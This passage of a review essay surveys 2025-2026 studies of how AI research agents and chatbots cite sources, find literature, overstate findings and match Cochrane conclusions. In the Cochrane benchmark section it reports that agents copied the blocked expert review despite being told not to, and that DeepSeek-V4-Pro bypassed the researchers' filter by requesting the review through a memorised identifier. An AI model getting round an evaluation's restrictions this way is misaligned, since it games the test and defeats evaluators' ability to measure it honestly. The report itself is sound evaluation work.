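### One-sided answers to debate questions

Deep research did not reliably produce balanced answers to debate questions. GPT-5's agent gave mainly arguments for banning bottled water when asked why it should be banned, and mainly arguments against a ban when asked why it should not. A reader who asked only one of these questions would get a long report that cites real sources but gives a misleading impression of the debate.

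Someone who asks "why should we ban bottled water?" is asking for reasons for a ban, so a one-sided answer partly reflects the question. The measure is also crude, because one opposing sentence in a report of 142 statements is enough to pass. That makes it more surprising that over half of GPT-5's reports failed. A fairer test might add a neutral question to the two loaded ones, to separate an agent's own slant from its tendency to follow the user's.

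The agents did use more cautious language. Perplexity's ordinary search gave overconfident answers to 82% of debate questions, compared with 6% for its deep research mode. But 63% of the deep research answers were still one-sided, so cautious wording may be a poor sign that an answer covers both sides.

### Working links and unsupported facts

DeepTRACE compared finished products, which differ in both their models and their search systems. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, instead gave 14 models web search and asked each to write reports with citations. The researchers work at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. A program extracted every pair of a sentence and a cited page, and each pair went through three tests:

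1. Does the link open a readable page?
2. Is the page about the same topic as the sentence?
3. Does the page support the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence?

A program ran the link test and automated judges ran the other two. These are the results for eight of the eleven leading commercial models:

| Model | Link works | Relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
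| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

For all eleven, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the judge found the facts supported in only 39% to 77% of pairs. The three openly available models did worse, mostly because they often failed to produce a report with citations.

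Commercial agents may have more broken links than these models did. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 16.2% of the links cited by two deep research agents did not open, compared with 6.8% for eight models with ordinary search. It classed 10.7% of the agents' links as invented, compared with 4.8% for the other models. But Google's agent gave 113 links per question and OpenAI's gave 41, so the agents' combined rates mostly reflect Google's. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links, less than the average for the models with ordinary search.

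Onweller and colleagues' support figures probably make the models look worse than they are. A pair fails if the page contradicts the sentence, if the page doesn't mention the fact, or if the judge is uncertain. GPT-5.4 scored 48%, but the 52% of its pairs that failed may include true statements, and even some that the cited page supports. The researchers reviewed between 50 and 100 of the judge's decisions by hand to calibrate it, but they don't report how often they agreed with it.

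How the program pairs sentences with sources adds to the failures. It also applies a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence that has none. Suppose a report says, "Migraine is a common cause of lost working days. Tavoprine reduces headache days in adults," and cites the invented Brandt and Ivers trial after the second sentence. The judge also checks the first sentence against the trial and fails it. That sentence lacks a source, but the writer has not misrepresented the trial. As in SourceCheckup, two sources that each confirm half of a sentence don't count together, and here such a sentence can fail twice, once against each source.

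The judge that checked facts may also have seen only part of each page. The relevance judge saw only the first 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues give no such limit for the fact-checking judge, which received "retrieved source content". If the same limit applied, it would have rejected any fact that appeared only after that point in a long article.

Each model probably answered only 30 questions, although Onweller and colleagues describe a set of 130. All 14 success rates they report are multiples of one thirtieth, and rates such as 83.3% and 16.7% are impossible with 130 questions. With so few questions, differences of a few points between models mean little. The questions came from DeepResearch Bench, a set of research tasks, and from BrowseComp, which *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes as short questions with single answers that are hard to find. Neither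 set is mainly about science, so the scores may not apply to scientific literature reviews.

Even so, the gap between relevance and support is too large to dismiss. It ranges from 19 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 49 for GPT-5 Mini, and *DeepTRACE* also found many faulty citations using different questions and a different judge. A test that checks only whether a citation links to a working, relevant page will miss most of these failures.

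### Does more searching make the citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls (searches and page visits) that two models could make. They report that as the limit rose from 2 to 150, support for cited facts fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The average fall, which they give as about 42%, is also in percentage points. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout.

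The percentages are also some evidence of how many pairs the judge checked. For example, GPT-5.4's score of 78.6% at two calls fits 11 supported pairs out of 14. The table gives the smallest counts that match the published percentages for links, relevance and facts.

| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Smallest matching count | Claude Opus 4.6 | Smallest matching count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 11 of 14 | 80% | 4 of 5 |
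| 10 | 46% | 45 of 98 | 74% | 29 of 39 |
| 30 | 43% | 58 of 135 | 69% | 9 of 13 |
| 50 | 38% | 54 of 142 | 61% | 30 of 49 |
| 70 | 36% | 38 of 107 | 62% | 29 of 47 |
| 100 | 37% | 16 of 43 | 59% | 27 of 46 |
| 150 | 17% | 20 of 120 | 58% | 11 of 19 |

The true counts could be multiples of these or other larger numbers. But if they are anywhere near this small, each row may come from only a handful of reports, and Claude Opus 4.6's change from 4 of 5 to 11 of 19 could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4's fall from 11 of 14 to 20 of 120 is harder to attribute to chance, since the first count is compatible with a true rate between about 52% and 92%, and the second with one between about 11% and 24%. But those ranges are too narrow because they treat every pair as independent, and one report on an awkward topic can contribute dozens of failures.

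GPT-5.4's decline is also uneven, with most of it between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150. From 10 to 100 calls, the score falls by nine points, which chance could explain at these counts. The main comparison is another sign of how much the choice of reports matters. There, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, lower than at any limit in this experiment, while GPT-5.4 scored 48%, higher than at every limit above two calls.

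Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model with more sources to combine confuses which fact came from where. If the decline is real, that explanation is plausible, but a higher limit on calls also changes what the model writes. After two calls, a report can make only a few claims, probably close to the text of the pages it found. A report based on dozens of pages is likely to make more specific claims and to combine sources within a sentence. The scoring penalises sentences that combine sources, even when the sources together support them. Longer passages between citations would also lead to more failures, because the program applies each citation to the text before it. The scores could therefore fall even if the model handled its sources equally well at every limit.

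Other studies haven't found a comparable effect, though they measured different things. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) increased the number of results per search from 5 to 20 for two smaller models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron. The searches found 8.6 percentage points more of the right documents, but the models didn't open the right pages more often, and the share of questions they answered correctly changed by only 0.5 points (95% interval −5 to 6).

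Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, measured how far a report's conclusions went beyond the evidence in the documents it cited. Systems that cited more documents tended to overstate more, with a correlation of 0.37. Within a single system, the correlation was only 0.03, which suggests that other differences between the systems explain the pattern.

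The depth experiment still shows that more searching did not improve how well sources supported either model's claims. The evidence that more searching does harm is weak for Claude Opus 4.6 and stronger for GPT-5.4, but it doesn't establish the size or cause of the harm. A more convincing experiment would use the same questions at every search limit and judge each sentence against all its sources together, and its paper would give the number of reports and claims checked.

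### Where in an agent the errors arise

Developers can't tell from an audit of finished reports which part of a research agent to fix. Many research agents consist of several components, themselves called agents, each with its own language model and instructions. A searcher finds pages and condenses them, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the final report. A fact and its citation can become separated or distorted at any of these stages.

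Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three openly available systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which had the top three places on a public leaderboard of open-source agents in May 2026. They compare each sentence a component writes with the material that the component received, not with the original web pages. An automated judge, GPT-5 mini, sorts errors as follows:

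1. If the component's input does not fully support the sentence, the error is a hallucination.
2. If the input supports the sentence only with the help of passages that have no citation, the error is reliance on uncited input.
3. If the supporting passages have citations but the sentence has none, the error is uncited output.
4. If the sentence has citations but lacks some that it needs, the error is insufficient citations.

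The method traces each faulty sentence in the final report backward, starting with the orchestrator. If the orchestrator's step passes the test, the method checks the component that supplied the supporting passage, and continues back until it finds an error or reaches a source document.

One traced error concerned the US Space Force. A searcher summarised several web pages and added a commitment to share tracking data with other agencies, which none of the pages mentioned. The researcher copied the claim into its notes with the URLs of real articles, and the orchestrator repeated it in the report. Both accurately passed on what they received, so the final sentence cited real articles for a fabricated claim.

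| System and component | Sentences with an error | Share of errors in final reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q orchestrator | 31% | 85% |
| AI-Q researcher | 71% | 15% |
| MS-Agent orchestrator | 17% | 53% |
| MS-Agent reporter | 62% | 47% |
| TrajectoryKit orchestrator | 93% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit researcher | 50% | 0% |

On 20 questions, citation recall was 59% for AI-Q, 29% for MS-Agent and 7% for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent's reporter writes the chapters, and its orchestrator then edits them.

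AI-Q's researcher made errors more than twice as often as its orchestrator, yet the orchestrator accounted for 85% of the errors that reached the reader. One reason is that much of what the researcher writes never gets into the report. The method may also exaggerate the orchestrator's share, because it works backwards and stops at the first error it finds. If the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method counts only the orchestrator's error.

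The three systems made different types of error. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were hallucinations, and most of the others were missing or incomplete citations for statements that the orchestrator's input did support. In MS-Agent, some citations pointed to internal notes that readers could not open. Readers can't check statements with these citation problems, but the statements may well be correct. TrajectoryKit's errors were more serious, because 95% were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that did not contain it. TrajectoryKit uses one small model throughout, while the other two use stronger models for the orchestrator. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference, although they did not test the same system with different models.

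In AI-Q and MS-Agent, components that summarized one document at a time had error rates of 1% to 6%. When AI-Q summarized several search results at once, 62% of the sentences had errors. The difficulty therefore seems to lie mainly in combining sources, which is also what makes these reports useful. This gives some support to the idea of information overload, though the AI-Q comparison also involves different tools.

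Hirsch and colleagues tested two fixes to AI-Q on 50 questions. They either gave the orchestrator excerpts from the original pages in place of the researcher's notes, or told it not to use uncited information. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to about 70% in both cases, with no loss in overall quality. The standard errors are three to four points, so an improvement of about five points could be due to chance. The excerpts also raised citation precision from 88% to 94%, which is somewhat stronger evidence of an improvement.

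The method is moderately accurate. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, its labels matched human annotators' labels 76% of the time (a kappa of 0.62), and the annotators agreed with one another only slightly better (0.71). The human check did not cover the other two systems. The method is probably good enough to show which component a developer should work on, but not to measure a small improvement.

Yu and colleagues make a distinction that this method doesn't, between failures of the tools, such as a malformed search or a page that blocks automated visitors, and failures to use evidence that the agent did obtain. A better model may not help if a site blocks the agent.

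### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated *DeepTRACE* or *Cited but Not Verified* on GPT-6 or the Claude Fable 5 models, so there is no comparable figure for how often the newest research agents cite sources that support their statements. *Autonomous Research Agents*, an August 2026 survey, reports that no benchmark checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the passage in the source, and the source's reliability.

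Recent benchmarks have tested some newer models on other qualities. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored reports from nine agents on 40 tasks. ChatGPT's deep research mode with GPT-6 had the best evidence score, 86 out of 100, compared with 70 for Claude Opus 5. The judge opened sources only for claims that might affect its verdict, so these scores don't show what share of claims the sources supported. When it chose the report with better evidence, its choice matched people's preferences only 59% of the time, the lowest agreement on any of the five qualities it assessed. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a topic a report covers, without checking its citations. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 57%.

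Singha Roy and colleagues come closer to auditing whether sources support a report's conclusions. They tested GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini Deep Research, among others. Their method extracts a report's main conclusions and searches all the cited documents for evidence that supports or qualifies each one. A judge then rates each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (badly overstated). One conclusion was that three techniques for reducing computation would together keep a very large model fast. The sources showed that each technique could help in particular settings, but none included a test of the combination. Checking facts one at a time could easily miss this overstatement, because each part of the conclusion had some support.

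On one set of research questions, the judge rated 27% to 29% of conclusions from the two GPT-5.6 models as materially overstated (a score of 3 or above). The figure was 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini. A human annotator agreed with only 62% of these ratings, so the true rates may be lower.

The researchers also checked how often two of the models opened the documents they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of them, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, the models relied on excerpts from the search tool. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the models to match their conclusions to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Either change alone helped much less. For these models, reading the sources they already had probably mattered more than finding additional ones.

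The newest models still overstate what a paper shows. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions. The questions came from newly accepted conference papers that the models could not see. GPT-6 Sol answered that one question, about predicting what personal information people will share, was substantially settled. But the study it cited had tested other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history.

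In 43 citations, the six models claimed that the cited paper answered or nearly answered the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. These were only the strongest claims about overlap, on questions chosen for being new, so this is not a general error rate. When the same models checked the cited papers in a separate step, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. On a larger set of constructed questions, three of the models rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones.

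Zyskind then used a fixed template to build answers from each model's separate verdict and its checks of the papers. The share of GPT-6 Astra's answers that clearly described an open question as open rose from 8% to 95%. Asking the models to state their verdict first and then write freely helped much less, because their descriptions of earlier papers still made the question sound partly answered.

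## Whether answers reflect the literature as a whole, 2025 to 2026

The tavoprine example showed that an answer can report its sources accurately and still mislead by leaving out other trials. It can also mislead by giving a trial of 30 people the same weight as one of 3,000. To detect either fault, a researcher has to compare the answer with something other than its own sources.

| Failure | Test |
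|---|---|
| Key studies are missing | Compare the sources found with the full list behind a published review |
| Minor sources count as much as major ones | Compare the model's classification of each paper with an expert's |
| The answer hides disagreement | Have specialists who know the literature grade it |
| Findings are stretched | Compare the scope of each conclusion with the original paper |
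| The overall conclusion is wrong | Compare it fact by fact with an expert review |
| Withdrawn papers appear without a warning | Ask about papers that journals have retracted |
| The sources have something to sell | Classify each link by its publisher |

Expert rubrics and DeepTRACE's measure of one-sided answers overlap with some of these tests, but neither starts from a full list of the relevant papers.

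### Missing studies

In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used a review whose sources they knew completely. Schultz had led this 2025 review of research on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. It covered 102 articles, published between 1968 and 2023, that contain the exact phrase "Spanish plume". Of these, 18 discuss the plume in any depth and 84 only mention it in passing.

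In July and August 2026, the researchers gave five tools the same prompt to find these articles. Codex, a coding agent that runs on the user's computer, found 42 of the 102, and Claude Code, another coding agent, found 15. ChatGPT's deep research mode found 40, Gemini's found 16 and Claude's found 7. Together, the five tools found 57. Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, so nobody could check the other 19.

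These totals make the omissions look worse than they are, because most of the 102 articles would add little to a review. But the tools still found only 4 to 12 of the 18 that matter.

Most of the shortfall came from limited access. Al Kalbani and colleagues ran both coding agents twice with the same prompt, first without a university library login and then with one. Codex's count rose from 42 to 82 and Claude Code's from 15 to 79. The gap between the two agents almost disappeared, so it had been due more to what they could open than to how well their models could search.

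Besides unlocking subscriptions, the login got the agents past websites that had blocked them. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but before login Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles in the set, because the site blocked its automated requests. Subscribers still faced other obstacles. Web of Science, a large index of papers, searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, and returned 11 results for the phrase, compared with 183 from Google Scholar. The journal *Weather* published about a third of the 102 articles, but its older articles are online only as scanned images, which a text search can't read.

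The resulting sample is skewed toward recent work. The five tools found 78% of the articles published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. A reader of the answer would see a list of real, relevant papers and no sign of this gap. Products built for research can have the same limit. According to McGill University, the more thorough modes of the literature tool Consensus read whole papers only if they are open access or the user has linked a university library, and otherwise rely on abstracts.

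A system with access to the literature can still choose the wrong studies. *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Meta-Analysis Articles from Nature Portfolio* describes a test based on 442 published meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The agents work with 140,000 papers, including decoys on the right topic that don't meet the inclusion criteria. Pacheco-Torgal (2026), in a blog post on the results, reports that no system recovered more than 52.7% of the studies that belonged, although the retrieval ceiling was 90.9%. If that ceiling is the share that the search step could supply, the agents lost far more studies during selection than during search.

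### Repetition and false consensus

In the next part of their study, Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools all 102 articles as PDFs, so that access was no longer a problem. They asked Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from uploaded documents, to record how each article used the term. All three correctly identified the 18 articles that used it substantially. However, Codex also classed 79% of the passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 77% and Claude Code 40%.

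Codex therefore labelled 84 of the 102 articles as substantial, and 21% of those labels were right. Labelling every article as substantial would have been right 18% of the time, so Codex's labels were almost useless for deciding which papers to rely on. Claude Code's labels were right 35% of the time.

This type of error can create a false consensus. An article that mentions the plume in passing probably takes its description from an earlier paper, so fifty such mentions may amount to one piece of evidence. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that a synthesis must, among other things, distinguish consensus from repetition, and independent evidence from repeated citation of one original result. The irrigation figures that Puy and colleagues traced show how extensively human authors can repeat earlier claims.

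The three tools then wrote a synthesis of the articles under ten headings. The researchers standardised the citation format and hid which tool had written each text. Two specialists graded the text under each heading from 1 to 5 on five qualities. Reviewer A was Schultz, and Reviewer B was a storm researcher who had not worked on his review.

| Tool | Words | Articles cited | Accuracy (A, B) | Insight (A, B) | Average of all five (A, B) |
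|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 3,624 | 41 | 4.2, 3.7 | 3.4, 2.3 | 3.7, 2.8 |
| Codex | 3,919 | 27 | 3.7, 3.8 | 3.2, 2.4 | 3.3, 2.9 |
| Claude Code | 7,480 | 79 | 4.3, 3.6 | 4.2, 2.5 | 4.3, 2.8 |

Both reviewers rated every synthesis higher for accuracy than for insight, but they agreed on little else. Reviewer A clearly preferred Claude Code's text, while Reviewer B scored the three tools almost the same. Their scores matched exactly 24% of the time, close to the 20% expected if both had chosen at random from five scores, so the ranking of the tools is very unreliable.

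Their written comments are more useful, because both reviewers objected to the same section, which was meant to cover where the literature agrees. All three tools wrote it with more confidence than the articles justified. NotebookLM claimed "absolute consensus", although the tools had been instructed in the prompt not to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it.

One synthesis described the plume as a layer of warm, moist air. Several of the 102 articles describe it that way too, so the statement would pass a citation check. But the 1968 paper that first described the mechanism defined the plume as warm, dry air lying above a moist layer, and the later articles misused the name. A model that judges a claim by how many sources support it will repeat this mistake, and only a reader who knows the history will notice.

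Citing more articles didn't give the substantial ones more weight. Claude Code cited 79 of the 102 articles, including all 18 substantial ones, which made up 23% of its citations. Codex cited only 13 of the 18, but they made up nearly half of its citations.

The prompt included several penalties for unsupported statements and no request for interpretation, which probably made the texts duller than necessary. It also listed four of the problems raised in Schultz's review, so the test doesn't show whether the tools would have found them unaided. When asked what research is still needed, Codex and Claude Code proposed work close to that recommended in the review, such as tracing the origin of the air across many events. This suggests some grasp of what the literature lacks, but the review had been public for over a year and the models may have been trained on it. The study covers one topic,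 with one run of each tool.

### Stretched findings

A summary can misrepresent a single paper by making its conclusion broader. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They looked for three types of broad conclusion in the originals and the summaries:

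- a claim about a whole category without any quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people studied
- a recommendation to do something, where the original only describes a result

They counted a summary as an overgeneralisation if it contained a broad conclusion and the original did not. One trial reported that dulaglutide, at two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It omitted the doses and the 26-week period and added a claim about safety.

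Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When simply asked for a summary, Claude 3.5 Sonnet included a broad conclusion in 31 summaries, DeepSeek in 46, ChatGPT-4o in 65 and Llama 3.3 in 89. The Claude models were the closest to the originals, and none of them differed from the originals by a statistically significant amount.

The researchers also compared the models' summaries of full articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists summarise new studies for doctors. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones. Odds ratios tend to make differences in frequency sound larger than they are. For example, ChatGPT-4o's odds of a broad conclusion were about nine times those of the original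 abstracts, but its count of 65 was a little over three times the abstracts' 20.

Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies made matters worse, nearly doubling the odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, with its count falling from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to that of telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this explanation.

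These figures may mostly measure a change of tense. The researchers define claims about whole categories as present-tense statements, and recommendations are usually in the present tense too. In their detailed results for four older models, the same number of summaries introduced a broad conclusion as switched from past to present tense, under every prompt. In one example, a summary changed "was associated with" to "is associated with" in a finding about weight-loss surgery and cancer. Few readers would act differently because of that change. Leading medical journals also favour the past tense, so the specialists' summaries may have scored well partly because of house style.

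The rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often a summary would mislead a doctor, although some of the changes are serious, as in the dulaglutide example. The overstated conclusions that Singha Roy and colleagues found in 2026 are better evidence about newer models.

### Conclusions compared with Cochrane reviews

The most direct test compares an AI system's conclusion with that of experts who have reviewed all the evidence. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) takes its expert conclusions from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. Cochrane reviewers search for every study that meets set criteria, assess the quality of each, and write a short conclusion that states how certain the evidence is. Doctors and health agencies widely treat these reviews as the best available summary of the evidence on a question.

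The researchers turned each review's objective into a question, which gave them 9,214 questions by October 2026. Their main results use 268 reviews published after the newest model's training data ended. A language model splits both the agent's answer and the expert conclusion into single facts, and an automated judge, GPT-5.4 mini, then labels them in two directions:

1. It compares each fact in the agent's answer with the Cochrane review and labels it supported, contradicted or not supported. The last label covers anything that the review doesn't contain.
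2. It compares each fact in the expert conclusion with the agent's answer and labels it supported or not supported.

The scores are:

factual precision = share of the answer's facts supported × (1 − share contradicted)

factual recall = share of the expert conclusion's facts that the answer supports

These measures differ from citation precision and recall because they don't use the agent's own references. Suppose an answer contains ten facts, of which the review supports five and contradicts two. Precision is the share supported (0.5) times the share not contradicted (0.8), or 0.40. If the answer covers three of the eight facts in the expert conclusion, recall is 0.375 and F1 is about 0.39.

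An agent with web access could find the Cochrane review and copy its conclusion. Jung and colleagues observed agents doing this even after telling them not to, so they tested the agents in a "clean room", where a filter removes the review, pages that mention Cochrane, and search results published after the review. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got around the filter by requesting the review from a database under an identifier it had memorised, and the researchers then blocked that method.

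| F1 | From memory | With search | With search, review blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 deep research | – | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| o4-mini deep research | – | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

With the review blocked, search barely helped the three models that the researchers also tested from memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored less than 0.01 points higher with search, and the other two scored slightly lower. Much of the models' apparent skill at weighing evidence had come from finding someone else's conclusion. Finding a published conclusion is a perfectly good way to answer an ordinary user's question when a recent review exists. The clean-room score is the better guide for questions that nobody has reviewed.

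Newer models do better. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.41 in the clean room, above every system in the table, but no model reached 0.50 on precision, recall or F1. The researchers add new Cochrane reviews to their live dashboard, SciConBench, and test the latest models every month.

Agents had more trouble synthesizing evidence than finding it. The researchers read 20 agent logs closely and found synthesis errors in 18, such as describing "very uncertain" evidence as if it were firm, or giving an effect size that appeared in none of the sources. Six logs contained errors in search or in the choice of sources. Across the benchmark, agents also often reversed the direction of a treatment's effect.

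A score of 0.41 does not mean that 41% of the answer is right, because a true fact from outside the review counts as a failure in precision, and recall falls if the agent emphasises different outcomes from those the reviewers chose. The expert conclusion itself scores 0.95 when submitted as the answer, so the scoring process can detect a match. But nobody has measured what a second team of experts would score if they wrote their own conclusion from the same studies. They would probably score well below 0.95, and without their score it's hard to say how far the agents are behind experts.

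Jung and colleagues also tested three products that the public and doctors use, without blocking the reviews. OpenEvidence, a search tool for doctors, scored 0.52, while Google's AI Overview scored 0.38 and its AI Mode scored 0.36. Between 51% and 59% of their answers contained at least one fact that contradicted the Cochrane review.

That last figure is less reliable than the F1 scores because it is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly labelled just 3% of facts as contradictions, an answer with 20 facts would have a 46% chance of getting at least one false contradiction. The judge's actual rate of false contradictions may be lower, but two doctors who labelled the same facts agreed on only 69% of them, so some errors are certain. The low recall is harder to dismiss, because OpenEvidence covered about half of the facts in the expert conclusions even though it could have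 found the reviews that contained them.

### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers for fraud or serious error, but the papers usually stay online and other authors keep citing them. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested whether AI tools warn users that a paper has been retracted. They chose the ten most cited retracted papers and five that journals had retracted shortly before May 2025. The set includes Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper in the *Lancet* that linked a bowel condition with autism, and an early trial of hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19.

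For each paper, the researchers gave five requests to the free versions of nine tools. The first two asked for an overview of the topic and for relevant articles, without naming the paper. The third asked for a summary of the paper. The last two asked whether it had been retracted and why. An answer failed if it used the paper without a clear warning, and calling the paper "controversial" or "heavily criticized" did not count as a clear warning.

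| Tool | All five answers correct (of 15 papers) | Retracted paper in an overview without warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The three tools made for research did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools rely on databases that aren't updated often enough, but they could not test this. The second column matters more to ordinary users, who would rarely think to ask whether a paper has been retracted. A tool can also score well in that column because it never finds the retracted paper. In a later check, newer versions of the tools found comparable unretracted papers in up to 90% of cases.

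Fifteen papers are too few to rank the tools, and the results come from the free versions available in mid-2025. Using retracted papers is the easiest of these failures to fix. Developers can't remove a retracted paper from a trained model, but a program can check every reference against a public list of retractions before the user sees the answer. A research tool could then exclude retracted papers, while a general chatbot could mark them as retracted, since it might have good reason to discuss one such as Wakefield's article.

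### Sources with something to sell

The reliability of a web page depends partly on who wrote it and why. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that researchers asked six chatbots whether stem cells can treat autism, Alzheimer's disease or cerebral palsy. Clinics in many countries sell such treatments without good evidence that they work. The researchers made 540 queries, set in five cities, and classified the publishers of the 5,025 links in the answers.

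Research institutions published 49.1% of the linked pages, businesses that sell treatments published 23.4%, and government and other public bodies published 3.7%. The sellers' share was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. Differences this large suggest that developers can substantially reduce links to sellers by changing how their products choose sources.

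About 17% of the commercial links led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autism that none of the questions mentioned. The researchers believe these clinics published pages about stem cells to appear in searches and attract visitors.

A count of links doesn't establish that the answers were wrong. A chatbot might cite a clinic's page to show that clinics advertise the treatment, then warn against using the treatment. But a seller's page can fully support the sentence that cites it, and the citation would then get the top score on a test of citation support.

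### Questions from the public

For a patient, the most important question is whether the whole answer would lead to a bad decision. The figure that has attracted the most attention comes from a study by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues, published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers put 50 questions to each of five chatbots and rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic. They counted an answer as problematic if someone without medical training who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly end up with an ineffective treatment or come to harm.

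The choice of questions explains much of the result. Tiller and colleagues picked five subjects that attract misinformation: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They worded the questions to push the models towards bad advice. One example in Newswav's *We are AI experts. Here are the dangers of using chatbots* is "Which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy to treat cancer?" A chatbot can answer this safely only by rejecting the premise. Open questions like this produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. The researchers acknowledge that their approach may have overstated how common such answers are.

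The models were also old. In February 2025, the researchers tested ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*. Some reports of the study are also misleading about Grok. BMJ Group's release gives 58% as Grok's share of highly problematic answers, but Newswav gives the same figure alongside 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI. If all of these answers were highly problematic, those three chatbots would have given 80 such answers, more than the total for all five, so the 58% must include the somewhat problematic ones.

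Studies that used more ordinary questions have found fewer dangerous answers, but still some. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues that tested Claude, Llama, GPT-4o and Gemini on questions from patients seeking advice. They found problems in 22% of Claude's answers and 43% of Llama's, but rated only 5% to 13% of answers unsafe. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports a test of newer models on questions about a wrist injury. Eight of 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, all from Copilot or Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none was potentially harmful.

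However, a narrow question about a wrist has few possible dangerous answers. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* tested five chatbots on 58 questions about vegetarian and vegan diets. Their advice was broadly useful, but all five gave some potentially harmful content. A rate of 20% therefore fairly describes how early 2025 chatbots handled questions designed to mislead them, but it is a bad estimate of the risk in asking a current chatbot about an ordinary complaint.

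### Human reviews as the standard

Most of these tests treat a human text as correct, and human texts have the same faults. The antidepressant trials that de Vries and colleagues studied show that the published record can exaggerate a benefit, and a review of published trials may repeat the exaggeration. Scientists also overstate their findings. In Peters and Chin-Yee's sample, 88 of the 100 abstracts from general science journals contained a broad conclusion. A model that copied those conclusions would pass the test even if the evidence didn't justify them.

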